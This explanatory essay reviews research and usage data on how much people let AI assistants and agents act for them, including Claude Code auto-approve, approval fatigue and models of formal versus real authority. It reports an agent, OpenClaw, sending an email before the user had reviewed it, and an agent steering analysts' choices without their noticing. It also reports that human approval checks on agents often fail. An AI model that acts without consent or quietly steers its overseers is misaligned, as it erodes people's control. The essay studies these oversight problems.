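If an airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours, the traveller can check the details after the purchase instead of before it, with the same effort, and catch the same mistakes. But if she forgets to approve a booking, she has no ticket and may have to pay a higher fare later, whereas if she forgets to check a completed one, she may be stuck with the wrong ticket. Once an email to a professor is sent, there may be no time to undo it.

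People in the forecasting experiments were almost as satisfied with a two-point limit on changing the model's forecasts as with a ten-point one. The tighter limit did little harm because the model usually forecast better than they did. If people respond to agents the same way, the danger is that a cancel button that seldom works might reassure them nearly as much as one that always does. The experiments didn't test this, because nobody in them had to undo anything.

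*From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of 287 results from more than 119,000 people, covers acceptance of AI both as a tool and as an agent that can make decisions with some autonomy. But to find out whether people who trust an AI's advice would also let it act, researchers need to ask the same people about both.

### Consulting an adviser or letting it act

In an experiment published in November 2026, Park and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain. Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation, and three AI advisers replied to each. One recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons, and the third used the participant's values to argue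 for the opposite option.

Participants next considered six new tasks, including responding to a conflict with someone close, allocating a charitable donation and screening job candidates. For each task, they chose which adviser they would consult and which they would let act for them, and they could answer "none" to either question. They answered "none" 12 per cent of the time for consulting and 38 per cent of the time for acting. Both questions covered the same tasks, so differences between tasks can't explain the 26-point gap.

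People accepted an adviser in 88 per cent of cases when it would only advise and in 62 per cent when it would act. So in roughly 70 per cent of the cases where people would consult an adviser, they would also let it act, assuming that anyone who would let an adviser act would also consult it. People refused to let an adviser act about as often for personal messages (37 per cent) as for decisions affecting other people (40 per cent).

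However, all the choices were hypothetical. Participants answered both questions about every task, which may have encouraged them to distinguish between the two. The acceptance rate of 62 per cent is also much higher than in most surveys about unsupervised shopping, perhaps because nobody's money or reputation was at stake. The experiment is better evidence that people distinguish between consulting an assistant and letting it act than of how many would let it act in practice.

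In a middle option, an adviser drafted a message for the participant to review. Participants declined this in 27 per cent of cases, a rate between the other two. That fits the idea that people object to losing the final say, but the drafting tasks involved different situations, so the comparison is less reliable.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that people want one sort of adviser for discussion and another for action. When reading the dilemmas, participants most often preferred the adviser that appealed to their values but argued for the opposite option (40 per cent of choices). That preference faded in the new tasks even when people were only choosing whom to consult, so the extra autonomy can't be the main reason. Participants could no longer see what the advisers would recommend, which may have made disagreement less appealing.

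### Twenty students and an email

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech watched an agent act. Each spent about 45 minutes with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. They used it for five tasks, with invented documents and a test email account, and rated each task on scales from 1 to 5.

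| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check for missing materials | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

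OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students mentioned this when describing the most confusing or risky part of the task. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent acted without permission, even if it did the work well. Eight students had a milder version of this reaction in the scheduling task, where they were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

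Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, not just when the stakes are high. They note that checking an assignment had higher stakes than the email but didn't lead to the same loss of trust. But the agent only identified the right file and didn't submit it, so the student could still check the answer. The contrast may therefore show only that people treat advice and action differently, whether or not the action can be undone.

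The regret is also partly the researchers' interpretation of ratings and comments, and asking students about the riskiest part of a task encourages complaints. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the discomfort may have been about quality. Every student did the tasks in the same order. A version of OpenClaw that showed a draft first might have caused no regret.

A sample of 20 is enough to detect a large difference within the group. The wish for approval was 1.8 points higher for the email than for any other task, which is very unlikely to be chance. But the sample is much too small to estimate how common an opinion is. Fifteen of the 20 students (75 per cent) asked for better previews. Even if the 20 had been a random sample of all students, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 91 per cent. They were all computer science students at one university,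 so the study provides very little evidence about how many people in general would feel the same regret.

### The user who follows every recommendation

Suppose a frequent flyer has asked an assistant to recommend 40 flights. She booked each one herself, exactly as recommended, and all of them were fine, but she still won't let the assistant book a flight for her. This may look like an irrational attachment to control, since her approval has never changed the outcome.

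The flight example suggests otherwise. If reading the details costs $3 and catches half the mistakes on a $300 ticket, it is worth doing whenever the error rate is above 2 per cent. Forty good flights don't prove that the rate is lower. Laplace's rule, a simple way to estimate the error rate from a record without failures, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. That gives 1 in 42, or 2.4 per cent, so checking is still just worthwhile. She would need about 50 good flights to bring the estimate below 2 per cent, and about 150 to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below it.

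Her record also covers only recommendations. An assistant that books flights can make mistakes that an adviser can't, such as paying twice or entering the wrong passenger's name. Forty good recommendations are weak evidence that it will avoid those mistakes.

A person may also know what she wants only when she sees the final details. One student in the OpenClaw study told the agent to send an email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a review. The student might have wanted "to include or exclude some particular context". Even a perfectly obedient agent can't avoid this problem, because the person hasn't yet thought of the instruction.

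These explanations become less convincing as the record grows. Suppose she has booked 500 flights through the assistant's own checkout, barely glancing at each one before pressing the button herself. Her check is catching few mistakes, and she has ample evidence of how the assistant handles bookings. It is then more likely that she still presses the button because she wants control, or wants the decision to be her own.

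A developer who sees only that a user accepts every recommendation can't tell why, or whether the user would let the assistant act without approval if given the option. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that users want a more autonomous assistant.

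## What usage records show about delegation

Developers can see what people ask their AI products to do, and OpenAI, Anthropic and the search company Perplexity have all published studies of these requests. Usage records show what people do rather than how they answer hypothetical questions. But people can delegate only what a product allows, and each product makes some ways of working easier than others.

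### How a model labels a conversation

The companies have a language model read the conversations. Anthropic's tool lets a researcher write a question, such as what type of guidance the person wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. The tool groups the answers into categories, and the researcher sees only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. OpenAI's method is similar. David Deming, an economist who worked on OpenAI's study, said the team asked a model, for example, whether each message was about work and whether it sought personal advice (Harvard University, 2025). The team then compared the model's answers with labels chosen by people.

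Anthropic sorts conversations into five types and groups them as automated or augmentative.

| Group | Type | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | Directive | Hands over a task with little back-and-forth, such as translating a document |
| Automated | Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then sends the result back for changes, such as a more casual tone |
| Augmentative | Task iteration | Works through successive versions together with Claude |
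| Augmentative | Validation | Asks Claude for feedback on their own work |
| Augmentative | Learning | Asks Claude to explain something |

OpenAI sorts messages by what the user wants. "Asking" means seeking information, "doing" means wanting ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task, and "expressing" means sharing views or feelings without seeking information or wanting ChatGPT to do anything.

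Neither system separates advising from acting. A request for a letter of complaint to an airline counts as "doing" in OpenAI's system and probably as "directive" in Anthropic's, although the user still has to send the letter. The two companies' percentages also aren't comparable, because OpenAI labels each message and Anthropic labels whole conversations. If a user asks for a draft and then asks nine questions about it, OpenAI would count 10 per cent of the messages as "doing", while Anthropic would give the whole conversation a single label.

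The labels also contain errors. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) checked their model's labels for Perplexity's browser agent against a reference set of 1,000 requests. The labels matched for 81 to 89 per cent of requests, depending on the category.

A constant error rate makes changes look smaller than they are. If a model mislabels one conversation in ten in each direction, a true rise from 30 to 40 per cent appears as a rise from 34 to 42. Changing the question is more dangerous because it can create a trend where none exists. Anthropic warns that its tool is sensitive to wording and that mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Some questions that outside researchers had tested successfully on a public set of chats produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's users.

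### Anthropic's figures from January 2025 to February 2026

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. The figures below are for Claude.ai, the chat product. Most come from Anthropic's report *Economic primitives* (2026), and the last comes from PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. The dates show when the conversations took place. Anthropic published the August figures in September 2025 and the November figures in January 2026.

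| Conversations from | Automated | Augmentative | Directive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |
| February 2026 | – | 53% | – |

Some sources give the automated share for early 2025 as 43 per cent rather than 41. They probably leave out the 3 per cent of conversations in neither group, which raises the share to about 42 per cent, and rounding could explain the rest.

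Directive conversations, in which people hand over whole tasks, rose from 27 to 39 per cent, but the automated share as a whole rose by only eight percentage points. The other automated type, the feedback loop, must therefore have fallen from about 14 to 10 per cent. Up to a third of the rise in directive use could be due to people who were already handing over the work but no longer sent it back for changes. For example, if Claude gets an email right the first time, a request that would have been a feedback loop becomes directive, even though the user wants the same thing.

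By November, directive use had fallen by seven points. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory of past conversations, may have led people to collaborate more with Claude. Returning students probably don't explain the change, because it occurred across many kinds of work and came mainly from task iteration rather than requests to explain concepts. Anthropic still sees an underlying trend towards automation, because the automated share was higher in November than in January. But three observations are weak evidence for a trend, and the augmentative share rose by another point in February 2026.

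*Learning curves*, a report by Anthropic (2026), found that people on average gave Claude slightly more autonomy in the same month. The two results are compatible, because someone can go through ten versions of a website with Claude and still leave most of the design decisions to it.

Businesses can also build Claude into their own software through a programming interface, or API. About three-quarters of this use was automated in late 2025, but that is weak evidence of what individuals prefer. A company that has Claude sort incoming invoices, for example, has designed the process to run without a person in each exchange.

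Automation through the API then fell sharply in February 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become a large part of the sampled API traffic. It splits a job into many small calls to the model, and Anthropic's system labels each call as a separate task. A job that someone handed over in a single prompt may therefore no longer look like one act of delegation, so the fall does not show that businesses had changed their minds about delegating.

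In chat, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier worked more iteratively than newer users and were much less likely to make directive requests, although Anthropic had expected experienced users to automate more. These long-standing users may have differed from the others from the start, and the data leaves out anyone who tried Claude and gave up. Still, the result is evidence against the simple idea that people delegate more as they get used to AI. Claude Code users, however, turn off approval requests more often as they gain experience, so the effect may depend on the product.

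### One prompt or thirteen rounds

For the Index's June 2026 edition, Anthropic had Claude rate how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Conversations that produced calculations and translations scored lowest, while those that produced websites, games and presentations scored highest because such work involves many choices. The score measures Claude's freedom over the content, not its permission to act, so a translation that the user publishes without reading could still score low.

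Anthropic then compared Claude Code with a combined group of ordinary chat and Cowork, another of its products. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The gap averaged 0.37 points across all conversations and was 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets.

A gap in averages like this can arise because people use Claude Code to make different things, because they leave more to Claude when making the same things, or both. In an invented example, people make only summaries and apps. In chat, summaries score 2 for autonomy and apps score 3, and apps are 20 per cent of the total, so the average is 2.2. In Claude Code, both score 0.25 points higher and apps are 32 per cent of the total, so the average is 2.57. Of the 0.37-point gap, 0.25 comes from greater autonomy on the same outputs and 0.12 from the larger share of apps. This split matches Anthropic's result, in which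 about two-thirds of the gap came from people leaving more to Claude on the same kinds of work.

The difference between products is clearest for blog posts. Anthropic found that people made similar requests in Claude Code and in chat or Cowork, but the typical conversation that produced a post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork and a single user prompt in Claude Code.

Blog posts take a very different number of rounds in the two products, which suggests that delegation depends on the product as well as on how much control people like to have over their writing. A chat window returns a draft and waits for a reply, which prompts the user to suggest changes. Claude Code can read the user's files, then write, revise and save the post before stopping. Someone who wants the same amount of control in both may therefore intervene many times in a chat window and never in Claude Code.

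Differences in delegation between chat and Claude Code may partly reflect which product people choose to open. Someone who wants to discuss every paragraph of a post will probably use chat, while someone who wants it finished may prefer Claude Code. Many Claude Code users are also programmers, who may be more comfortable leaving a machine to work. A single prompt from them may point to notes and earlier posts that a chat user would have to explain over several rounds.

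Model choice is another possible factor, but it can't explain most of the gap. Fifty-four per cent of Claude Code sessions used Opus, Anthropic's more capable model, compared with 10 per cent of chat and Cowork conversations. Among conversations that used Sonnet, the mid-range model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. This comparison doesn't account for differences between the users.

Perplexity's data shows more directly how much delegation depends on the product. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares sessions that began with nearly identical requests in Perplexity's search product and in Computer, its agent. Search worked on its own for 33 seconds per session and Computer for 26 minutes, about 47 times as long. Search users often had to divide the task into steps and carry them out themselves, while Computer users' later requests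 were more often about checking or extending the work. Because users chose which product to try, the comparison can't show how much of the difference reflects what they wanted. But the wording of a request evidently reveals little about how much work the person will end up delegating.

Users can also still make the main decisions when these products have more autonomy. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

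### Asking and doing in ChatGPT

OpenAI's records cover far more people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is a study of consumer use up to July 2025, when about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 per cent to more than 70 per cent. Practical guidance, information and writing together accounted for nearly 80 per cent of conversations.

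OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classified 49 per cent of messages as "asking", 40 per cent as "doing" and 11 per cent as "expressing". OpenAI concluded that people value ChatGPT most as an adviser. That may be true, but advice was also what ChatGPT did best in 2025, so the figures can't show whether people would have preferred an assistant that acted for them.

"Doing" was more common at work, where it made up 56 per cent of messages, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. Much of this delegation was modest. In two-thirds of writing requests, people supplied their own text for ChatGPT to edit, criticise or translate.

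OpenAI's 2026 update, *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. The 2025 figures imply a ratio of about 1.7, if a little over 70 per cent of messages were personal. The gap may have widened, but different samples could also explain the change. "Asking" is still the largest category outside work.

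These updates miss a growing amount of usage because OpenAI's public data on ChatGPT excludes business accounts and Codex, its agent for programming and other computer work. If someone stops asking ChatGPT about a spreadsheet and gives the whole job to Codex, the data no longer includes that work, even though the person is delegating more.

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied both products together. They counted users and output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates.

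| Group, June 2026 | Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

Delegation looks rare among individuals when measured by users but substantial when measured by tokens. The token figures probably overstate it, because an agent generates a lot of text while working that the user may never read. A few heavy users also strongly affect the totals. Codex produced 88.3 per cent of all tokens for engineers with business accounts, but its share for the average engineer was only 26.8 per cent.

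Even people who use Codex don't always let it act. About 40 per cent of exchanges with Codex involved no outside tool, such as a program or file system, while 22 per cent of exchanges with ChatGPT did involve one. Johnston and colleagues point out that tool use is an imperfect measure, since a simple question may trigger a web search.

People are, however, giving Codex larger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1 per cent of individual users sent at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6 per cent did. The sample included only users who had let OpenAI train on their data. Errors in the estimates could explain the twelvefold rise only if they changed a great deal in five months. The models behind Codex also improved over this period, so people may have wanted to hand over such jobs all along.

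The way people use AI at work can change quickly. In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams produced almost none of their AI output through Codex. The share reached about 20 per cent by early April and about 75 per cent within another month, while the company was running training sessions and encouraging staff to use Codex across their work.

Better tools, training and an employer's encouragement are more likely to explain such a large change in a few weeks than a shift in lawyers' underlying taste for control. OpenAI is an unusual workplace, with unlimited use and staff who know the models well, so the same campaign might achieve much less elsewhere. Johnston and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the differences between groups. If adoption depended only on what the model can do, it should be similar wherever the same model is available.

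### What people asked a browser agent to do

The 2025 study by Yang and colleagues comes closer to measuring action. It covers Comet, a Perplexity browser with a built-in agent that can fill in forms, send email, book flights and buy things. They counted a request as "agentic" only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as a calendar, so a web search alone didn't count.

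The records cover July to October 2025, the agent's first months. People who worked in digital technology were the largest group, making up 28 per cent of users and 30 per cent of agentic requests. Students made up 12 per cent of users but almost 16 per cent of requests. Use was much higher in richer countries.

Productivity accounted for 36 per cent of agentic requests, learning and research for 21 per cent, media for 16 per cent and shopping for 10 per cent. Personal use made up 55 per cent of requests. The most common single task was help with course exercises (9 per cent), followed by summarising research, creating or editing documents, and finding products or research material (6 or 7 per cent each).

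Even when people had an agent that could act, many of their most common requests were for finding, summarising and writing. A request to find products counts as agentic if the agent clicks through a shop's website, but the user may end up with only a list. This pattern fits the surveys in which people were happier to let AI compare products than buy them. However, shoppers search more often than they buy with or without an agent, so the small number of purchases doesn't prove that people are reluctant to let an agent buy for them.

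Frequency also explains why usage records and surveys can rank tasks differently. Wheeler's respondents wanted to delegate travel more than any other area of life, but travel and job-hunting together made up only about 14 per cent of requests to Comet's agent. Most people book only a few trips a year, while a student may have exercises to do every day.

Early users strongly influenced the results. Comet went first to subscribers to a $200-a-month plan and some people from a waiting list. They were 4 per cent of users but made 19 per cent of agentic requests, on average nine times as many each as people who joined when Comet opened to everyone in October. Yang and colleagues excluded business accounts and private browsing. Their results describe enthusiasts in 2025 well but are a poor basis for predicting what a typical person would delegate.

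### The views of 9,700 Claude users

Usage records alone can't show what people think about the work they hand over. In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying Claude users and linked their answers to records of how they used its products. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June and excluded anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people.

People with a larger share of automated sessions thought AI could do more of their work. They were also more optimistic about its effect on every aspect of their jobs that Anthropic asked about, including pay, security and meaning. Delegating may make people less afraid of AI, or, as Anthropic acknowledges, enthusiasts may be readier to delegate. The results barely changed when Anthropic compared people who had used Claude for the same length of time. That only partly addresses the second explanation, because new users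 can be enthusiastic about AI too.

The published results don't settle whether people delegate as much as they want. Anthropic asked people how much of their work AI could do, not how much they wanted it to do. The closest question about wishes was what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. More than half hoped for meaningful work alongside AI or new opportunities, and more than half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs, so some must have mentioned both. Wheeler's respondents similarly wanted AI both to do the work and to collaborate.

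The sample has serious selection problems. Anthropic invited a random sample of its users, but people chose whether to respond, and infrequent users dropped out of the analysis. About 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American workers. Only 12 per cent were women, and the automated share of their sessions was 7.3 points lower than men's after adjusting for occupation. If the women who responded were typical, a sample with equal numbers of men and women would have an average automated share almost three points lower. The sample also excludes people who avoid Claude because they dislike delegating, and reweighting can't correct for their absence.

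A handful of sessions is also a rough measure of a person's habits. Someone who automates half of their work could easily have 12 or 13 automated sessions in a random sample of 20, or four in a sample of five. This sampling error makes the link between behaviour and opinion look weaker than it is.

### A memo that someone rewrites

Anthropic's system labels conversations as automated or augmentative, but the label may not show how much a person contributed to the finished work or checked it. Suppose an office worker asks Claude for a memo in a single message, then spends two hours rewriting it. The system would probably label the conversation automated, even though the worker wrote much of the final memo and approved every word. It would probably label a conversation augmentative if a worker went through 13 rounds with Claude, even if that worker then sent the memo to the whole company without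 checking it.

Researchers at Stanford University, working with Anthropic, studied how people use Claude's output. In more than half of conversations, people brought Claude a consequential task, meaning one that affects others or is hard to undo. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work suggested that people keep such tasks for themselves. But people most often brought it such tasks when seeking professional guidance, especially on law and money, and they may have made the final decision themselves afterwards. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted.

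The Stanford researchers also found that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it verbatim. A model can judge this only from the conversation. If the worker with the memo doesn't mention spending two hours rewriting it, the record looks the same as if they had sent it unchanged. Other research on Claude conversations has the same limitation. Of 24 behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilled use of AI, only 11 are directly visible in chats, according to the news site The Decoder. The others include telling people that AI helped to write something.

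People may leave output unread because they trust the agent or because they don't have time to read it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced.

Companies could learn more by asking a random sample of users, soon after a session, what they did with the result and whether they had wanted the assistant to do more or less. They could also randomly assign users to versions of the product that stop for feedback more or less often, then offer them the other version. If users who had the version that stops less often kept it, they were probably getting the autonomy they wanted. If most switched, the original usage records mainly reflected what the product made easy.

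## What it shows when users stop approving each step

Claude Code lets users decide how often it stops to ask permission. Until August 2026, it normally asked before running a command or changing a file, but users could turn these requests off with a setting called auto-approve. In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people used this setting. They are more direct evidence about delegation than the automated share of chat conversations, because the setting concerns permission to act.

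People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.

As with the long-standing chat users, part of the difference may arise because people who reach 750 sessions differ from those who don't. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Even these heavy users ran about half or more of their sessions without full auto-approve.

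Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers catch problems when Claude asks for permission, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

Users seem to interrupt mostly to steer the work. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a survey of 203 developers who use programming agents. Sixty-five per cent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky command. A rising interruption rate therefore suggests that people are watching, but it is weaker evidence that they would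 catch a harmful action.

### The longest runs and the typical run

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of uninterrupted Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. Only about one turn in 1,000 is longer than the 99.9th percentile, so a few people can start giving Claude Code much bigger jobs without changing the median.

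The 99.9th percentile of turn length helps show what the most ambitious users are trying, but it is almost no help in understanding ordinary use. It also depends on who is using the product. Suppose heavy users account for half of all turns, and two in every 1,000 of their turns last more than 45 minutes, while nobody else's do. Then one turn in 1,000 overall lasts more than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If newcomers join and heavy users' share of turns falls to a quarter, the percentile drops, even though nobody has changed how they work.

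The longest Claude Code runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests that this happened partly because of the new users and partly because people returned from holiday with more tightly defined work.

Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The long runs had lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so better models could not fully explain the increase. But the median run of 45 seconds is weak evidence that people are reluctant to delegate, because it may only show that most requests are small, such as fixing one line of code, and don't need a long run.

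### Trust or tiredness

When Claude Code does ask, people nearly always say yes. Users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the figure was 97 per cent in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Together with the growing use of auto-approve, this could mean that users want a more autonomous agent:

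1. Users see over many sessions how Claude Code behaves.
2. What they see makes them trust it more.
3. Because they trust it, they would rather it acted without asking, even if answering took no effort.
4. They therefore accept its requests and eventually turn them off.

Or it could mean that they are tired of clicking:

1. Claude Code asks very often, and nearly all of its requests are harmless.
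2. Reading them takes attention and hardly ever changes what happens.
3. Users stop reading, so each request becomes a mere delay.
4. They turn the requests off to avoid the delay, although they would still like to decide about the few actions that matter.

In the delegation rule from the flight example, trust lowers the loss a user expects from errors, while tiredness makes supervising more of a burden. Either can lead the user to choose auto-approve. A developer needs to know which it was, because trusting users would be happy with fewer questions of every kind, while tired users want the product to ask only about important things.

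The acceptance rate doesn't show whether people read requests before approving them. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, someone who reads every word will also accept 97 per cent. A better test is what people do with a bad request. Anthropic paid for an experiment on this with 1,053 professional testers, who worked on programming tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused.

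Refusals fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to requests because they get so many. But about five in six testers missed the command even early on, before they had much reason to be tired. They weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and some may not have understood the command. People who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests. The experiment is strong evidence that approvals often go unread, but weaker evidence that fatigue is the main cause.

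Programmers give both explanations. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, followed by a survey of 115, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time, and 21 per cent approved by default. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". But 32 per cent of respondents said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, which supports the trust explanation. Another finding was that 22 per cent refused to give blanket permission.

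Neither general carelessness nor ignorance of the dangers explains the unread approvals. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61 per cent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70 per cent compared with 43 per cent).

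Wu and colleagues found that the kind of work accounted for only 2 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy developers gave agents, while stable differences between developers accounted for 28 per cent. The surveys by Wheeler and Shao showed the same pattern in what people said they wanted. This suggests that users don't adjust autonomy much according to how far they trust an agent with each kind of work. Many agents also set permissions for a whole session or project, so a developer who trusts the agent with tests but not with security may have no convenient way to set different permissions for each.

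How users treat plans is the clearest sign that they still want to make decisions. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for a whole job before starting, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms users can compare with what they wanted. A user may reject a plan only to ask for improvements, but has to read it first.

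### What an unread approval is worth

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) makes a useful distinction here between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager may have the right to reject any project but no time to study them. If the manager and the subordinate want roughly similar things, the manager does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, since choosing blindly could turn out worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the manager could overrule any proposal.

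In their model, the manager learns enough to choose well with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. The manager's favourite project is worth *B* to the manager. The subordinate's favourite is worth a fraction *α* of that on average, so *α* measures how closely their interests match. The manager's expected payoff is:

***EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of becoming informed**

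The first term covers cases where the manager knows enough to choose, and the second covers cases where the manager approves the proposal without that knowledge.

Suppose the best result of a task is worth $100 to a user, and an agent's proposals deliver 90 per cent of that value on average. A user who studies every proposal gets $100, minus the cost of studying. A user who approves everything unread gets $90, the same as if the agent had never asked, and loses the time spent clicking. Studying the proposals adds $10, so it is worthwhile if it costs $3. If the agent improves until its proposals deliver 98 per cent of the value, studying them adds only $2, less than it costs, and approving them unread is the sensible choice.

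The right to refuse can still be useful to a person who isn't using it, because they can start reading again if a strange request appears, but only if they notice it among the ordinary ones. Having that right may also make them answerable for the result of whatever they approve. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46 per cent worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. People in the blame experiments escaped some of the punishment by giving away a decision, but someone who approves without reading may lose control and still be blamed.

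Aghion and Tirole also describe "contingent delegation," in which the subordinate starts work without prior approval and the manager can stop it later. Stopping work is disruptive, so the manager intervenes only when a mistake would do more harm than the disruption. Auto-approving an agent's actions and interrupting it when necessary is very similar. A programmer who watches the agent and occasionally stops it may have more real authority than one who approves 100 requests without reading them, so turning off approval doesn't necessarily mean giving up control. This is only true if the programmer can stop or undo the action.

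In the model, supervisors who have too much to oversee also lose real authority to their subordinates. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour employees worked. Staff had begun building tools to help them monitor the agents.

Even people who read and discuss a proposal may have less authority than they think. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study data with a programming agent and recommend a policy. For each of several decisions, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made an honest case for it. On the analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it had no influence. More than half considered the final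 recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the analysts may have found its arguments convincing. Still, the coin flip determined most of the decisions. Better explanations may therefore get people to read more requests without giving them much more control.

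### How to tell the explanations apart

A developer could test for fatigue by reducing the number of approval requests without changing what the agent may do. It might randomly assign some users to a version that groups harmless steps into one request and still requires separate approval for serious ones. If 40 per cent of sessions used auto-approve in the ordinary version and 15 per cent in the grouped version, the volume of requests would account for 25 of those 40 points. If the share stayed at 40 per cent, users probably wanted more autonomy.

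*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Claude Code already asks 84 per cent fewer questions when it works in a sandbox, an isolated area that limits the damage an agent can do. But a sandbox also makes mistakes less harmful, so a fall in auto-approve among its users would not by itself show that fatigue drives auto-approval. The paper also describes approving a plan once as an alternative to approving every step.

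It would also help to follow the same people over time, and to ask them what they want before they have seen any requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) did something close to the second. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of tasks such as booking a ride to the airport. Some of them set four standing rules beforehand about which actions the agent could take, which it couldn't, and which needed approval. In most of their rules, they chose to have the agent ask for approval.

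These participants wanted a say before any approval requests had tired them out, which counts against the idea that people simply want AI assistants to have more autonomy. But across the study, people explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, so they made little use of their power to refuse.

The conditions programmers set for giving an agent more freedom also suggest that they want to limit what they delegate. Of 175 answers that Wu and colleagues analysed, 66 per cent cited more reliable work, and 59 per cent cited limits on what the agent could do, a clearer view of what it was doing, or ways to undo its mistakes. Overall, inattention and fatigue explain the unread approvals better than trust does. Trust probably contributes to the use of auto-approve, but there is little sign that users want to give up decisions about the aim and direction of the work.

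### Replacing the requests with automatic screening

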